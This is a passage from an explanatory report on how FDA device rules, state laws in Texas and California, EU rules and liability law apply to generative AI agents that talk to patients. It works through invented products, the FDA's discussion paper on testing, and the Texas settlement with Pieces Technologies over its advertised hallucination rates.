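The FDA's January guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version about software that gives a doctor a single answer instead of a list. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that such software still fails the conditions, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, the FDA will not enforce the rules against a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will still regulate a tool that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.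 Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance doesn't specify how far ahead a tool must predict to avoid regulation. The FDA can also withdraw its leniency. It made these changes without asking for public comment, and Gonzalez and Newberger question whether it put innovation ahead of patient safety.

Another exemption covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, such as a sleep tracker. The FDA excludes from it products whose output people use to make treatment decisions, such as choosing a dose. A wellness product may suggest that seeing a professional could help, but it may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal, so it could not tell a user that they may be having a heart attack. The agency also warns that qualifying as a wellness product does not show that a product is safe or effective.

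### Three invented products

Suppose a clinic's automated agent phones patients to remind them of a colonoscopy. This is scheduling, so the software is probably not a device, even if it also reads out the clinic's own fasting instructions. But if a patient asks whether to stop his warfarin and the agent works out an answer, it is recommending treatment to a patient. One product can contain both device and non-device functions, and the FDA can regulate the device functions separately.

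Callers regularly raise clinical questions on scheduling calls, so the company can't dismiss these questions as rare exceptions. Its safest legal course is to have the agent pass every clinical question to a member of staff, because an agent that decides which symptoms are urgent is already giving a kind of medical advice.

The second product phones patients who have missed a warfarin tablet and tells them how much to take that evening. It is very likely a device because it recommends a dose directly to the patient. Calling it non-diagnostic would be accurate but wouldn't change that. The software might be exempt if the company instead sold it to pharmacists and showed them the guideline behind each recommendation.

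The third is a chatbot that its maker advertises to people with chest pain, to help them decide whether to go to hospital. It does not qualify for the decision-support exemption because it advises patients and because the decision is urgent. If the maker sold it to doctors instead, the urgency would still disqualify it. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* includes advice on doses and emergency care among the functions with potentially more serious consequences.

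A general chatbot can receive the same question. Its maker can argue that it sells a general tool, like a search engine, and does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment. But if the maker advertises help with health questions and pays physicians to write criteria for emergency referrals, those facts suggest that it does intend the chatbot to give such advice. This gives the company a reason to avoid careful work on emergencies, because such work could weaken its legal position.

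A disclaimer may not settle the matter either. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes information for patients less directive. A patient told that his chest pain is probably muscular, and that he should talk to his doctor, might reasonably wait for the doctor's office to open instead of seeking emergency care.

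### What clearance would require

A company can usually get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. New types of device with low or moderate risk have a separate route, and the riskiest devices need full approval. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way", and that would apply to Hippocratic AI's agents too. An early applicant would therefore have no obvious product to compare its own with.

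Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that two products that draft findings from chest X-rays, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, received Breakthrough Device designation in 2026. The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but it is not permission to sell. A radiologist reviews the drafts from both products, so neither designation shows how the FDA would treat software that talks directly to patients.

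Clinicians' ratings would not give an applicant a fixed intended use, because nurses can rate thousands of calls without anyone specifying which patients the product is for. An application for the warfarin service might limit its use to adults who have missed one dose, exclude pregnant women, and list the questions the agent must pass to a pharmacist.

The company would also need a validation plan that sets the pass mark before the test. For example, the plan could require no dangerous advice in 3,000 calls about missed doses. By the 3/n rule, passing would put the rate of dangerous advice below about one in 1,000. One dangerous answer would fail the version even if its average score had improved, a result the company could call a success if it hadn't fixed the pass mark in advance.

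The work clinicians already do could form part of this evidence. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists types of evidence the FDA is considering, including standardised patient interactions, clinicians' judgements of results, and shadow deployment, in which the software runs on real cases without affecting care. Hippocratic AI's test calls resemble standardised patient interactions, but the agency would want to know how the company chose the situations and who graded the calls.

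Controlling later changes may be the hardest requirement for these companies. Hippocratic AI announced Polaris 4, Polaris 5.0 and Polaris 6 Ultra within about a year. The maker of a cleared device must decide whether each significant change needs a new submission. It can agree on a change-control plan with the FDA in advance, specifying which changes it may make and how it will test them. A plan might allow a new list of drug names but require a new submission for a new primary model. The plan would also have to cover every round of training on clinicians' rankings, because each round changes the model.

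Many companies build on another company's foundation model, which the supplier may update. The FDA has raised the possibility that suppliers could file confidential information about their models with the agency. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise any medical use, and the device company would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency's proposed tests would apply to the finished product as patients or clinicians would use it, not to the foundation model.

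Hippocratic AI evidently expects the FDA to matter to its business. In May it announced that it had appointed Avik Ray, a physician and data scientist, as a vice president to lead its FDA regulatory strategy and work on an expanded programme of clinical publications. It also hired a chief legal officer from Nevro, a medical device maker. These appointments don't show whether the company plans to seek clearance or to argue that its agents don't need it.

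### How the FDA might test generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which set no new rules. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. Rick Abramson, who directs the agency's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance.

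The paper rates risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A background article about warfarin would rank low on independence, and software that changes a prescription by itself would rank high. Software can also move up that scale during a conversation, which a test with a single question would miss. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency is asking about systems that become more directive over several turns, and about the dangers of both too little and too much escalation.

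The FDA is also considering a competency test modelled on the way doctors qualify. The software would first be tested on benchmarks of its knowledge, communication and safety, and the company would then confirm the results under clinical conditions. This approach avoids the impossible task of testing every sentence a patient might say. The comparison with doctors is limited, though, because a company can replace the model that passed with a different one overnight.

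The agency has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This approach would work best for errors that leave a record, such as a wrong appointment. It would be riskier for advice given by phone, where harm can easily go unreported.

### Delay or self-assessment

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports rating devices by how independently they operate and how much harm they could cause, but warns that a badly calibrated system could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 decision-support guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it added conditions with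 no basis in the statute.

Delaying a service that works can lead to deaths. If the service would prevent 20 emergency admissions a month, a nine-month review means 180 admissions that it could have prevented. But the review is supposed to establish whether the service works. If it instead causes five admissions a month that nobody connects with the calls, it will have caused 180 after three years and may still be running.

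When testing is voluntary, the company that profits from the result can choose the test situations, train the graders, define harm and decide what to publish. Hippocratic AI's claim of 99.89% correct advice comes from voluntary testing. The clinicians involved may be honest, but they can't make the company publish an unfavourable result.

Independent testing could solve much of this problem without a full device review for every product. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain test data, run parts of the competency test or judge clinical results. This arrangement would need some protection against companies seeking out the most lenient tester.

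### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

A safety claim can get a company into legal trouble even if its product is not a medical device. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries and notes in hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software and that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. A hallucination here is false or misleading output. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, which is the same number.

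The Texas Attorney General's Office investigated and concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. It alleged a possible breach of the state's law against deceptive trade practices and announced a settlement on 18 September 2024.

The agreement required Pieces to explain in its marketing what its accuracy figures meant and how it calculated them. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company could instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. The State AG Report says Pieces also had to disclose known risks of error and avoid misrepresenting its products' accuracy. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* adds that the company would make sure hospital staff knew how far to rely on the software. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000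 per violation, but Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) indicates that the settlement included none.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement focused only on that rate and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented what the company had signed. The agreement lasts five years, though the company pointed out that the attorney general could rescind it on request after one year. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the advertised rate was false.

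The requirement to define the figure matters because the number of severe errors it allows depends on what is being counted. 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe errors if the rate applied to whole summaries, but could contain almost 1,080 if it applied to individual statements and each summary had 20 of them. Either way, collecting the evidence would take a lot of work. To support a limit of one in 100,000 summaries with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

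The settlement binds only Pieces, but its terms are a useful test for other companies' claims. Under those terms, Hippocratic AI would have to explain what its 99.89% figure measures and which version of its product the figure applies to. A hospital can put the same demands in its contract without waiting for an attorney general to act.

### State and European rules

Some states require companies or hospitals to tell patients when they are dealing with AI. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices use generative AI to communicate clinical information to patients. On a phone call, the patient must hear a disclaimer at the start and the end, and be told how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt, but nobody can review a live call in advance. The law does not cover administrative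 matters such as appointment reminders, but it would begin to apply if a reminder call turned to clinical information. Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to disclose their use of AI in treatment.

Another California law, AB 489, took effect the same month and bars AI products from implying, in advertising or in what they tell users, that a licensed professional is giving the advice. An agent that introduced itself as "your nurse" would clearly risk breaking this law, which gives Shah a legal reason to avoid the word. These laws address deception about who is speaking, so a patient can hear a proper disclaimer and still get the wrong dose.

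The European Union also starts from a product's intended purpose. A company generally needs certification from an outside body before it can sell software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The EU's AI Act classes AI in such software as high-risk and adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

### When a patient is harmed

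Suppose an agent advises Mary, the invented heart-failure patient, to eat less salt although only one of her legs is swollen. She dies of a blood clot, and her family sues. They could argue that the developer sold a defective product or failed to warn of a known weakness. They could accuse the hospital of choosing the service carelessly, using it for the wrong patients or leaving its phone line unstaffed. If a nurse read the call summary and overlooked the swelling, they could also sue her or her employer for malpractice. A nurse who only ranked answers to train the model would be much less likely to be sued, because Mary was never her patient.

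Several parts of such a case are unsettled. American courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product, which matters because product liability can apply even if the developer took reasonable care. It is also unclear whether a court would compare the agent with a competent nurse, with similar software or with no call at all. Makers of drugs and devices can often defend themselves by showing that they warned the doctor, but that defence is hard to apply when the software speaks directly to the patient.

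The supervising clinician may carry more of the blame than is reasonable. If she must approve 200 summaries a day, a developer can point to her signature as the final safeguard, even though she will predictably miss some errors. Her lawyers would answer that the hospital set the workload. A contract can decide whether the developer or the hospital ultimately pays, but it does not normally remove the patient's right to sue either one.

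Stricter regulation could make it harder for Mary's family to win. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that full FDA approval of a device blocks many claims under state law. The ordinary clearance route usually offers much less protection, and a developer with neither approval nor clearance has none. The family could also use the developer's advertising against it, because a promise of "zero safety issues" may count as a warranty or as evidence that the company misled the hospital.
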